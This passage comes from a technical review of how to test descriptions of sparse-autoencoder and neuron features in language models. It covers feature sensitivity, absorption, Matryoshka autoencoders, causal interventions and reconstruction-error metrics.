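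In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think this was because some descriptions were too general.

They applied the test to a dictionary of about 1 million features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. Most features scored well on it. But of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. A judge could predict the activity of these features from a description, yet they often stayed inactive on new text of the same kind.

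Ten texts per feature is a small sample. If the texts were independent, a feature that responds to 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 probably respond to a larger share of similar texts than their scores indicate. The same feature would score 0.2 or less less than once in 10,000 tries, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 23 that scored that low. But the texts may have other problems. Eight of the 23 scored zero, and for three of those the new passages may have put the crucial words at the start, with no context before them.

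A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. Human annotators checked this by comparing 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from.

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the feature but failed to activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one text "unrelated" |
| Real text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
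| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

This is good evidence that careless writing is not the main cause of the low scores, although at least one annotator was also an author of the study.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. In Gemma Scope, it ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 latents and from 0.85 to 0.87 for those with 1 million. At a given size, dictionaries with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity. Sensitivity also fell as size increased in all seven types of autoencoder that the researchers tested at smaller dictionary sizes.

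These averages leave out 51% of latents at the smallest Gemma Scope size and 79% at the largest. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in the sample and those that were inactive on more than 10% of their own shortened excerpts. Without the second exclusion, latents that need a long context would look unreliable only because the excerpts were too short. The decline remained when the researchers changed the excerpt cutoff or adjusted for how often features are active. However, the excluded latents are disproportionately rare or dependent on context.

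### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries tend to divide broad features into narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 latents, they found one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 latents, and one of 16,384 had many more. Splitting need not be a problem if each narrower latent has a clear meaning of its own.

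Sometimes, though, the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some of the cases its meaning covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and studied it with a spelling task. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by a few solved examples. The spelling determines the correct answer, so the results don't depend on a judge who could make mistakes. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize each first letter from the model's activations at the word. The probe also provides a direction for each letter, and they looked for the latents that best matched that direction.

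One dictionary had separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", which is ordinary splitting. In another dictionary, a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" detected such words fairly well (F1 of 0.81) but was inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe as the "starts with S" latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activations.

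The researchers then set the "short" latent to zero, which greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S. After they removed the part of the latent that pointed along the probe's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the model was still using the information that "short" starts with S, which the dictionary had stored in the "short" latent.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{t}$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The word "short" produces the activation $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$. An ideal dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both are active with value 1. Now let the "short" latent take over a share $\delta$ of the other's job, so that its direction becomes $\mathbf{t}+\delta\mathbf{s}$. The "starts with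 S" latent then only needs the value $1-\delta$:

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{s} + (\mathbf{t}+\delta\,\mathbf{s}) = \mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. With the penalty used by Templeton and colleagues, which multiplies each value by the length of its direction, the cost is

$$\lambda\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\,\right]$$

This penalty falls from $2\lambda$ with no absorption to about $1.41\lambda$ with full absorption. The penalty for other words that start with S stays the same, so training favors a general latent that doesn't fire on the absorbed word. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for a penalty without the length factor, which falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$. The argument requires only a hierarchy, in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one.

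Simulations with four planted features agreed with the proof. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was present. Absorption also appeared in autoencoders that cap the number of active latents instead of using a sparsity penalty, because merging two features into one latent allows another latent to be active.

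Absorption can be partial. When the specific feature also occurred alone 5% of the time, the general latent still activated alongside it, but at 0.67 instead of 1. A test that counts any value above zero as active would miss this.

### Measuring absorption

To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues first identify the main latents for a letter. They start with the best one and add another whenever it raises the F1 of a combined classifier by more than 0.03. This prevents ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.

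They then collect the words on which all the main latents are inactive but the probe gives the correct letter. For each word, they estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each active latent were zero. A word counts as absorbed if one latent has a clearly larger effect than any other and its direction is at least slightly aligned with the probe. The final score is

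$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words with the letter that the probe recognizes}}$$

Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The score is probably an underestimate, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will give its answer, so changing the activations at the original word has little effect.

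*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, replaces the causal step so that the measure works at every layer. The absorbing latent must instead supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction. This is easier to apply, but it no longer checks that the model uses what the latent supplies.

A low absorption rate can also be misleading. Standard ReLU autoencoders had low absorption rates in the first version of the benchmark, but the highest of any type after Karvonen and colleagues improved the autoencoders' training. They believe the earlier dictionaries scored well because many of their latents were dead (almost never active). A latent that is never active can't absorb anything. Dead latents can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

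First letters are convenient to test, but few people use a feature dictionary to study spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the measurement to families of concepts and counts partial absorption. These families are closer to harmful requests, where a latent for one kind of harm might absorb part of a general latent.

### What Matryoshka autoencoders gain and lose

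Changing the size or sparsity of a standard dictionary does not remove the problem. In Gemma Scope, first-letter latents from very sparse dictionaries were seldom active on words starting with other letters, but they missed many words starting with the right one. Latents from less sparse dictionaries missed fewer of those words but were active on the wrong words more often. None of the dictionaries matched the linear probe.

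Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training instead. Their largest dictionaries have 65,536 latents, and the loss adds up the errors of five reconstructions of the activations, made from the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents and from all 65,536. If a "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and a "short" latent comes later, switching off the "starts with S" latent on "short" makes the smallest reconstruction worse, because it doesn't include the "short" latent.

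Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with a standard one of the same size on Gemma 2 2B. Both had an average of 40 active latents per token.

| | Matryoshka | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer, and automated interpretability scores were about the same. The extra training time looks worthwhile for someone who needs general features that don't miss cases they should cover.

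*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) identified another problem. If a dictionary is too small to give two correlated features a latent each, it mixes part of one into the latent for the other, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a smaller error than reconstructing one perfectly. In a simulation with one latent and two features in a hierarchy, the latent's alignment with the specific feature was about a quarter of its alignment with the general one. The inner groups of a Matryoshka autoencoder are small dictionaries, so this mixing affects them more. Giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss improved results on several benchmarks, but the paper shows that a single set of weights can't always remove both problems.

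Tian and colleagues found that features in Matryoshka autoencoders, as in other autoencoders, became less sensitive as the dictionaries grew, despite the low absorption rates on first letters. Either absorption of other concepts is still common in these dictionaries, or features miss cases for other reasons too.

### A narrow feature with the wrong name

A feature with gaps may have a consistent meaning that is narrower than its name, and sometimes this is clearly the case. *SAEExplainer* describes a latent that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Text written from that label does not activate the latent at all, but text written from a narrower description, about the programming language Dart, activates it strongly. One of the base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found seemed to follow no rule until they noticed that the strings it responded to were encodings of ordinary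 text.

The base64 latent also shows a weakness in the sensitivity test. To most readers, base64 that encodes text looks like any other base64. A language model shown 15 examples might write strings that don't encode text, and human annotators would probably say they look the same as the real ones. The latent would then get a low sensitivity score even though it follows a precise rule. The human check makes careless writing by the language model an unlikely explanation for low scores, but it can't rule out a pattern that both the model and the annotators missed.

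A narrower name should therefore count as correct only if it predicts the feature's activity on new text, including text that resembles the missed cases. "Starts with S, except for 'short'" describes one known gap but doesn't help predict the next. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a test of five coffee-related latents from one dictionary, using groups of words chosen to fit their separate descriptions. Activity on these words did not distinguish the latents from one another. Better descriptions might still exist, but the available ones do not show that each latent has its own narrow meaning.

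Evidence from inside the model can help when rewording fails. If the model uses the same direction for the missed cases as for the others, the gap comes from the dictionary. The experiments on "short" show this for one word. Bussmann and colleagues give another example, from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, a latent for female words is active on "she", "her" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents for the same model, the corresponding latent is inactive on "Lily", which has its own latent. Only the dictionary changed, so this gap doesn't show that the model has a concept of female words that excludes "Lily".

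A team with a "harmful requests" feature could write a narrower description from half of the missed requests and test whether it predicts the feature's activity on the other half. If it doesn't, the team could train a probe on labeled requests, check whether the probe recognizes the missed ones, and measure whether removing the probe's direction changes the model's response to them. A narrower description that passed its test would correct the claim about the feature, but an alarm based on the feature would still miss 30 of every 100 harmful requests.

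## Testing descriptions of what a feature causes

Suppose a neuron is active on every mention of a year and on nothing else. The description "years" then has perfect precision and recall. But if all of the neuron's outgoing weights are zero, nothing later in the model depends on it, so editing it would not change how the model handles dates.

A description can also miss the role of a feature that the model does use. Huang and colleagues point out that two neurons may both be described as "numerical values" even though one, in the first layer, detects a number and the other, in a middle layer, compares two numbers. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that is active in text about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding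 war", so someone who amplified it to get more business writing would get more talk of war.

To find out what a feature does, researchers change its value and compare the model's behavior before and after. They do this in three main ways:

- Ablation sets the feature to zero, or to another fixed value such as its average, to show what the model does without it.
- Steering sets the feature higher or lower than the input would, to show how the output changes. FADE's faithfulness measure is a test of this kind.
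- Interchange gives the feature the value it has on a different input, to show whether the output changes to match that input.

### The double test

Huang and colleagues ran two tests on the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron is active on all and only the inputs that its description covers, and whether changing the neuron changes the model's behavior as the description implies.

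The average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 for 300 high-scoring descriptions come from the test of activity. To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each one. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the text fit the description. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the correctly paired ones were still informative.

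Some of the errors followed a pattern. A neuron described as "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and was inactive on some names of days that did not. Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active on words for large ones. Among 100 descriptions with recall errors, Huang and colleagues found at least six that named a concept but left out its opposite.

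The other half of the study used interchange. Take the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes with "2024". The researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's value, and inserts that value into the run on the original prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to "2001". Let $M(s)$ be the model's answer to prompt $s$, and let $M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)$ be its answer to prompt $b$ when neuron $a$ has the value it takes on $s$. The neuron passes on this pair of prompts if

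$$M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b) = M(s)$$

Huang and colleagues designed two tasks for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. These concepts cover about 80,000 descriptions, or 27% of the total. The tasks included converting miles to kilometers, naming a country's capital and choosing the right pronoun for a name. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts, built from at least 30 words or phrases that the model handled correctly. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

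They intervened on groups of neurons, ranging from 1% of those available to all of them, and chose the groups in three ways:

| How they chose the neurons | Result |
|---|---|
| At random | The baseline |
| By how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept | About the same as random on most tasks, but better for numbers |
| By how closely their activity tracked the concept's words in the test prompts | Much better than both on every task |

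In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. That 20% is still about 1,280 neurons. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect on the model's behavior.

This test is strict because it counts only changes to the model's top answer. A neuron that makes "2001" only slightly more likely doesn't count. The same standard applied to all three ways of choosing neurons, so strictness doesn't explain why the descriptions did little better than chance. More importantly, the researchers used the test prompts themselves to choose the neurons that tracked the concept, which gave those neurons an advantage. The experiment is good evidence that these descriptions, written in 2023, were a poor guide to which neurons to edit, but much weaker evidence about whether neurons have describable roles.

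More recent work suggests that small groups of neurons often do. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. In another task, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer. They found these neurons by using gradients to estimate each one's effect on the output, without descriptions.

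### Descriptions drawn from outputs

Explainers usually see only the text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on that text with two kinds of description based on the feature's effects.

One method, vocabulary projection, estimates which tokens a feature promotes directly from the model's weights. If $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction, then

$$\mathbf{u} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

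gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activations into scores for the next token. The explainer reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

The other method, token change, sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. It captures how later layers use the feature, which vocabulary projection ignores. This may be why vocabulary projection's output scores were worse in early layers. The researchers estimate that both methods need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than searching a corpus for activating text.

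Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested all three kinds of description on 12,160 neurons and SAE latents from four models. For the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five. For the output test, the researchers steered the feature while the model containing it continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They repeated this with two other random features. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

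Input-based descriptions usually did better on the input test and output-based ones on the output test, often by large margins (up to 15–30%). Descriptions that combined all three sources beat those from any one source on both tests in nearly every case. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain over the next best method was 6–10%. In one exception, neuron descriptions that another team had selected for high simulation scores remained best on the input test.

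It makes sense that combining the sources works, because one test rewards describing what activates the feature and the other rewards describing what it promotes. The description "War, in the context of business competition" covers both. But some of the gain on the input test may come from the combined descriptions being longer. The test uses the highest activation anywhere in a sentence, so one activating token can be enough, and the researchers suggest that a longer description gives the language model more chances to include one. The test also compares the feature's activity only with its activity on unrelated sentences, so it rarely penalizes a description that is too broad.

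Even the best methods produced descriptions that passed the output test for only about 66% of features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. For features in MLP layers, the best results were between 45% and 50%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy, so some accurate descriptions may have failed it.

They also compared input-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one. For the remaining 13%, the two had no clear relation. A feature can therefore have more than one description that passes both tests.

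Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate latents that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on what such latents promote, and these prompts activated 62% of them in the residual stream and 9% in MLP layers. In about three quarters of the successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the start-of-text marker. The successful cases show that these latents can activate, but not that they ever do so in ordinary text.

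### What a neuron adds

A neuron's output can be simpler than its inputs. Shone and Dunlap explain that a neuron in an MLP layer adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Many different inputs may activate the neuron, but they can change only the size and sign of what it adds.

For example, a description of the inputs to their "John" neuron would have to list both password cracking and the Gospels, while "adds the name John" covers both. The sign of the activation also matters. This neuron has its effect when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its vector, and someone who read only the tokens that the vector promotes would get the wrong description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues simplified this by not distinguishing the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses.

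The fixed vector could promote several unrelated concepts at once, which would make the neuron's output as hard to describe as its inputs. Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% or fewer suggests that this is rare. Because the figure is a share of cases rather than neurons, many neurons may still do it occasionally. But it is good evidence that responding to unrelated inputs does not by itself give a neuron a confused role.

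Tigges and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by tracing what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output. Most of the neurons they studied had only one kind of role, or one that mattered far more than the others. For neurons like these, a description of the role may be shorter and more accurate than a list of everything that activates them.

### When an intervention misleads

Intervening on an SAE latent can damage the model in ways unrelated to that latent. The SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ differs from the model's activations $\mathbf{x}$ by an error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. If a researcher changes one latent and replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with the new reconstruction, this also removes $\mathbf{e}$ from the activations.

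Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with its own activations, 70% with the reconstruction, and 65% with the reconstruction and one latent set to zero. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would attribute the whole 25-point loss to zeroing the latent, but using the reconstruction had already lowered accuracy by 20 points.

The solution is to add the error back. If the edit changes the latents' values from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ and the reconstruction from $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ to $\hat{\mathbf{x}}'$, the error-preserving edit is

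$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}}' + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + \sum_i (f_i'-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Now only the latents that the researcher changed alter the activations. If the researcher changes none, the sum is zero and the model gets exactly its original activations, which provides an easy way to check the code. However, $\mathbf{e}$ may still contain information about the concept, in which case ablating the latent would understate how much the model relies on the concept.

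Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that preserving the error does not make the edited activations natural. A very large value, or a combination of latents that never occurs in real text, may push the model into a state that no input would produce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limited this problem by choosing steering strengths that shifted next-token predictions by a fixed, modest amount. Stronger steering gave similar scores on 800 features but produced more degenerate text.

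A harder problem is that an edit can produce exactly the predicted answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a small example based on work by Makelov and colleagues. A model has three activations, and its output is the sum of the last two. On input A the activations are (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. On input B they are (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. Only the third activation makes the outputs differ, because the first doesn't affect the output and the second is 0 on both inputs.

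Now suppose someone proposes a feature that points equally along the first two activations:

$$\mathbf{v} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1,0)$$

The feature's value is $\sqrt{2}$ on A and 0 on B, so it distinguishes the inputs perfectly. Giving it A's value while the model processes B changes the activations to

$$(0,0,0) + \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{v} = (1,1,0)$$

The output becomes 1, as it is for A. The feature has passed both of Huang and colleagues' tests, although the model doesn't use it to distinguish A from B. The feature reads the difference between A and B from an activation that has no effect on the output, and writes it to one that is normally zero. The third activation, which the model does use to distinguish them, is still 0.

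Swapping the three activations one at a time reveals the mistake. Giving B the first activation from A produces (2, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The second activation is the same on both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing. Only swapping the third changes the output to 1. The example shows that this kind of error is possible, but not how often it happens in real models.

Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. Suppose either of two features is enough to make a model give a certain answer, and both are active. Setting either one to zero doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. Ablating both would change the answer. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Huang and colleagues'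 failure to change behavior through any single neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neurons have no role.

Ablating a group of features can reveal their causal role, but ablating a large group may damage the model for unrelated reasons. Comparing the effect with that of ablating random groups of the same size helps to distinguish the group's role from general damage. Steering effects can similarly be compared with those of a random direction of the same length. A researcher can also steer with values that the feature takes on real inputs, and check that the model keeps its other abilities. The RAVEL benchmark, for example, scores whether an edit changes one fact about an entity without changing other facts about it.

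### Grading the evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues classify evidence as weak, moderate or stronger for four kinds of claim. A prediction claim is that a feature helps predict some outcome, such as whether an answer is false. A control claim is that changing the feature is a good way to change the model's behavior.

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | A label based only on selected activating examples | Correct predictions of activity on new active and inactive inputs | Success on hard negatives and counterexamples, and in distinguishing the feature from similar ones |
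| Prediction | A correlation in the training data | Good results on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Good results in new settings, calibrated probabilities, equal supervision for each method, and checks for confounding and data leakage |
| Mechanism | Features that are active together, or changes in behavior without adequate controls | A targeted intervention with the predicted effect | Tests that change the input's meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other routes through the model |
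| Control | A few selected successes | Better results than a baseline, with other abilities also tested | Baselines with equally careful feature selection and control, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

By this standard, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test gives moderate evidence about mechanism at best. The judge has to distinguish the feature's effect from those of random features, but the test doesn't check which route the effect takes. Chanin and colleagues' work on the "short" latent comes closer to the last column, because it traced the latent's effect on spelling to the part of its direction that represents "starts with S".

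The same experiment can support one claim and not another. In the example with three activations, interchange reliably changes the output, so the proposed feature could be useful for control. But the claim that the model uses this feature to distinguish A from B is false.

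## What it means for a set of features to be complete

A dictionary may hold thousands of accurately described features while the model does much of its work through something that none of them captures. Researchers who call a set of features complete can mean any of four things:

- Reconstruction: the features add up to something close to the original activations.
- Preserved behavior: the model still works when the reconstruction replaces its activations.
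- Coverage: the set has a matching feature for every concept on a stated list.
- Full recovery: the set contains every true feature.

An exact reconstruction would also preserve the model's behavior, because later layers would receive the same numbers. If the reconstruction is inexact, a set can be complete in any one of these senses but not the others. Suppose a layer represents two unrelated properties, indentation and negation, each present in half of all passages. Indentation adds a vector of length 10, which has no effect on the rest of the model. Negation adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, which the model's answer depends on. Negation is then the only true feature, because it is the only one the model uses.

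| Dictionary | Variance explained | Model still works | Covers "indentation" | Contains every true feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indentation only | 99% | No | Yes | No |
| Negation only | 1% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both, but the negation latent never activates | 99% | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose one dictionary contains only a feature for indentation, which explains 99% of the variance, and another contains only a feature for negation, which explains 1%. If the list of concepts contained only "negation", the first dictionary would cover none of the list and the second would cover all of it.

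A dictionary can also reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's behavior without containing the true feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that always lie along a single direction $\mathbf{v}$, with varying size $a$. Take a direction $\mathbf{u}$ perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ and build two latents that lean to either side of it:

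$$\mathbf{d}_{\pm} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

When $a$ is positive and both latents have the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their components perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a\mathbf{v}$. Reversed copies of the two latents handle negative $a$. At $\theta = 80°$, each latent points far from $\mathbf{v}$. A second dictionary could use a different perpendicular direction and reconstruct the activations just as well, with latents almost perpendicular to the first's.

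Ablation would also mislead here. Removing one of the two latents leaves a squared error of about $8.3a^2$, while removing both leaves only $a^2$, so each latent seems more important than the pair. The proof concerns TopK autoencoders, which keep the $k$ largest latents and don't penalize the size of their values. Such a penalty would discourage this solution, because the two values add up to about $5.8a$, while a single latent along $\mathbf{v}$ would need a value of only $a$.

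Researchers can measure full recovery when they have planted the features themselves. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) notes that the generating factors are unknown for real models, so studies measure reconstruction, concept detection and steering instead.

### Explained variance

The usual measure of reconstruction compares the dictionary's squared error with the error of always predicting the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

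$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \lVert \mathbf{x}_n-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert \mathbf{x}_n-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means no error, and 0 means the dictionary does no better than always predicting the average activation. OpenAI's study of GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reports the fraction on the right as normalized mean squared error.

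Large activations can dominate the fraction of variance explained. Suppose one token in 1,000 has an activation vector 100 times as long as the others, always in the same direction. That direction accounts for about 91% of the variance, so a dictionary with one useful latent could explain 91% while reconstructing almost nothing on the other 999 tokens. Conversely, missing a small but important signal may barely lower the score. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error allocates a dictionary's capacity by distance in activation space and doesn't directly measure whether a given concept remains predictable from the reconstruction.

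### Loss recovered

To test whether the model still works, researchers insert the reconstruction at one layer, let the rest of the model run, and measure the loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. They often report the result as loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

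Here $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after replacing the activations with something uninformative. Zero ablation sets every activation at that layer to zero. In the residual stream, this destroys everything the model has computed about the text so far, and the loss becomes so large that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

For example, suppose the original loss is 2.0. Zero ablation raises it to 12.0, and mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, raises it to 7.0. A dictionary that gives a loss of 2.2 recovers 98% of the loss under the zero baseline and 96% under the mean baseline. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses a third formula, $2 - L_{\text{SAE}}/L_{\text{original}}$, which would give the same dictionary 90%. Its author warns readers not to compare such scores across papers without converting them. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*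 lists loss recovered under both the zero and the mean baseline for every dictionary, so readers can see how much the choice of baseline changes the score.

Loss recovered also hides how difficult the last few hundredths of a unit are to gain. A language model's loss falls quickly early in training and very slowly later. The alternative is to ask how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the dictionary inserted. If the loss approaches a floor $L_\infty$ as a power $\alpha$ of compute, then

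$$\frac{C_{\text{equivalent}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{original}}-L_\infty}{L_{\text{SAE}}-L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose the floor is 1.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.15. These values are only illustrative, and the results are sensitive to them.

| What predicts the text | Loss | Loss recovered (zero) | Loss recovered (mean) | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with dictionary A | 2.20 | 98% | 96% | 1/30 |
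| Model with dictionary B | 2.40 | 96% | 92% | 1/280 |
| A separate model trained with 1/1,000 of the compute | 2.55 | 95% | 89% | 1/1,000 |

The two dictionaries differ by only two percentage points when measured against the zero baseline, but by a factor of about nine when measured in compute. The small separate model scores 95% even though it contains none of the original model's activations.

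The best-known published figure is from OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024), which reported that passing GPT-4's activations through its autoencoder gave the performance of a model trained with roughly 10 times less compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), which adapts the language model to its autoencoder, still cites this result as an example of the performance lost. In July 2024, Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the original compute. He extrapolated this estimate from general scaling curves. It also covers only one autoencoder at one layer, and inserting several at once could reduce performance further.

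Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 work, agreed in the same discussion that zero ablation gives "misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed in principle but said that the right scaling curve is usually hard to find, so he tends to report the plain change in loss. The plain change is the safest number to publish if the original and ablated losses appear next to it, because readers can then calculate loss recovered themselves.

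Even if the loss barely changes, the dictionary may not have all the features. Bushnaq notes that a dictionary with half or a tenth of the model's features might raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Rare features are the easiest to miss this way. If the model uses a feature on one token in a million, and leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by 0.000005.

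### What the reconstruction error contains

If a dictionary merely lacks some features, a linear map should be able to predict its error fairly well from the activation $\mathbf{x}$. Suppose the dictionary lacks one feature, whose direction $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. The error on each token is then $(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$, which a linear map can compute exactly. Real features overlap, so the prediction would be less than perfect.

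In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text because those are easier to reconstruct and would have made the dictionaries look better than they are.

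A linear function of the activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. It explained less of the variance in the error vector itself, between 15% and 72% depending on the dictionary. An autoencoder that shrinks every feature slightly would also produce a predictable error, but the researchers found that shrinkage did not explain most of the result.

They then asked how much of the activations remained unexplained after adding the predicted error to the reconstruction. In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active latents per token, this nonlinear error stayed about the same as dictionaries grew. The total error did shrink, but toward a floor above zero. In the journal version, *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders*, the curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B is

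$$\text{unexplained share} = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

where $W$ is the number of latents. Nonlinear error makes up 0.122 of the floor. The formula gives the following breakdown, in percent of the variance.

| Latents | Total unexplained | Shrinks with size | Predictable, does not shrink | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
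| No limit | 18.6 | 0 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

If the trend continues, no dictionary of this kind, however large, would explain more than about 81% of the variance at this layer. The 81% figure is extrapolated from a curve fitted to dictionaries of limited size.

Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part to missing features that larger dictionaries learn. When they trained new autoencoders on each part of the error, those trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and produced less interpretable latents than those trained on the shrinking part. The nonlinear part is therefore less likely to consist of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would learn. It still affects the model's predictions, because each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

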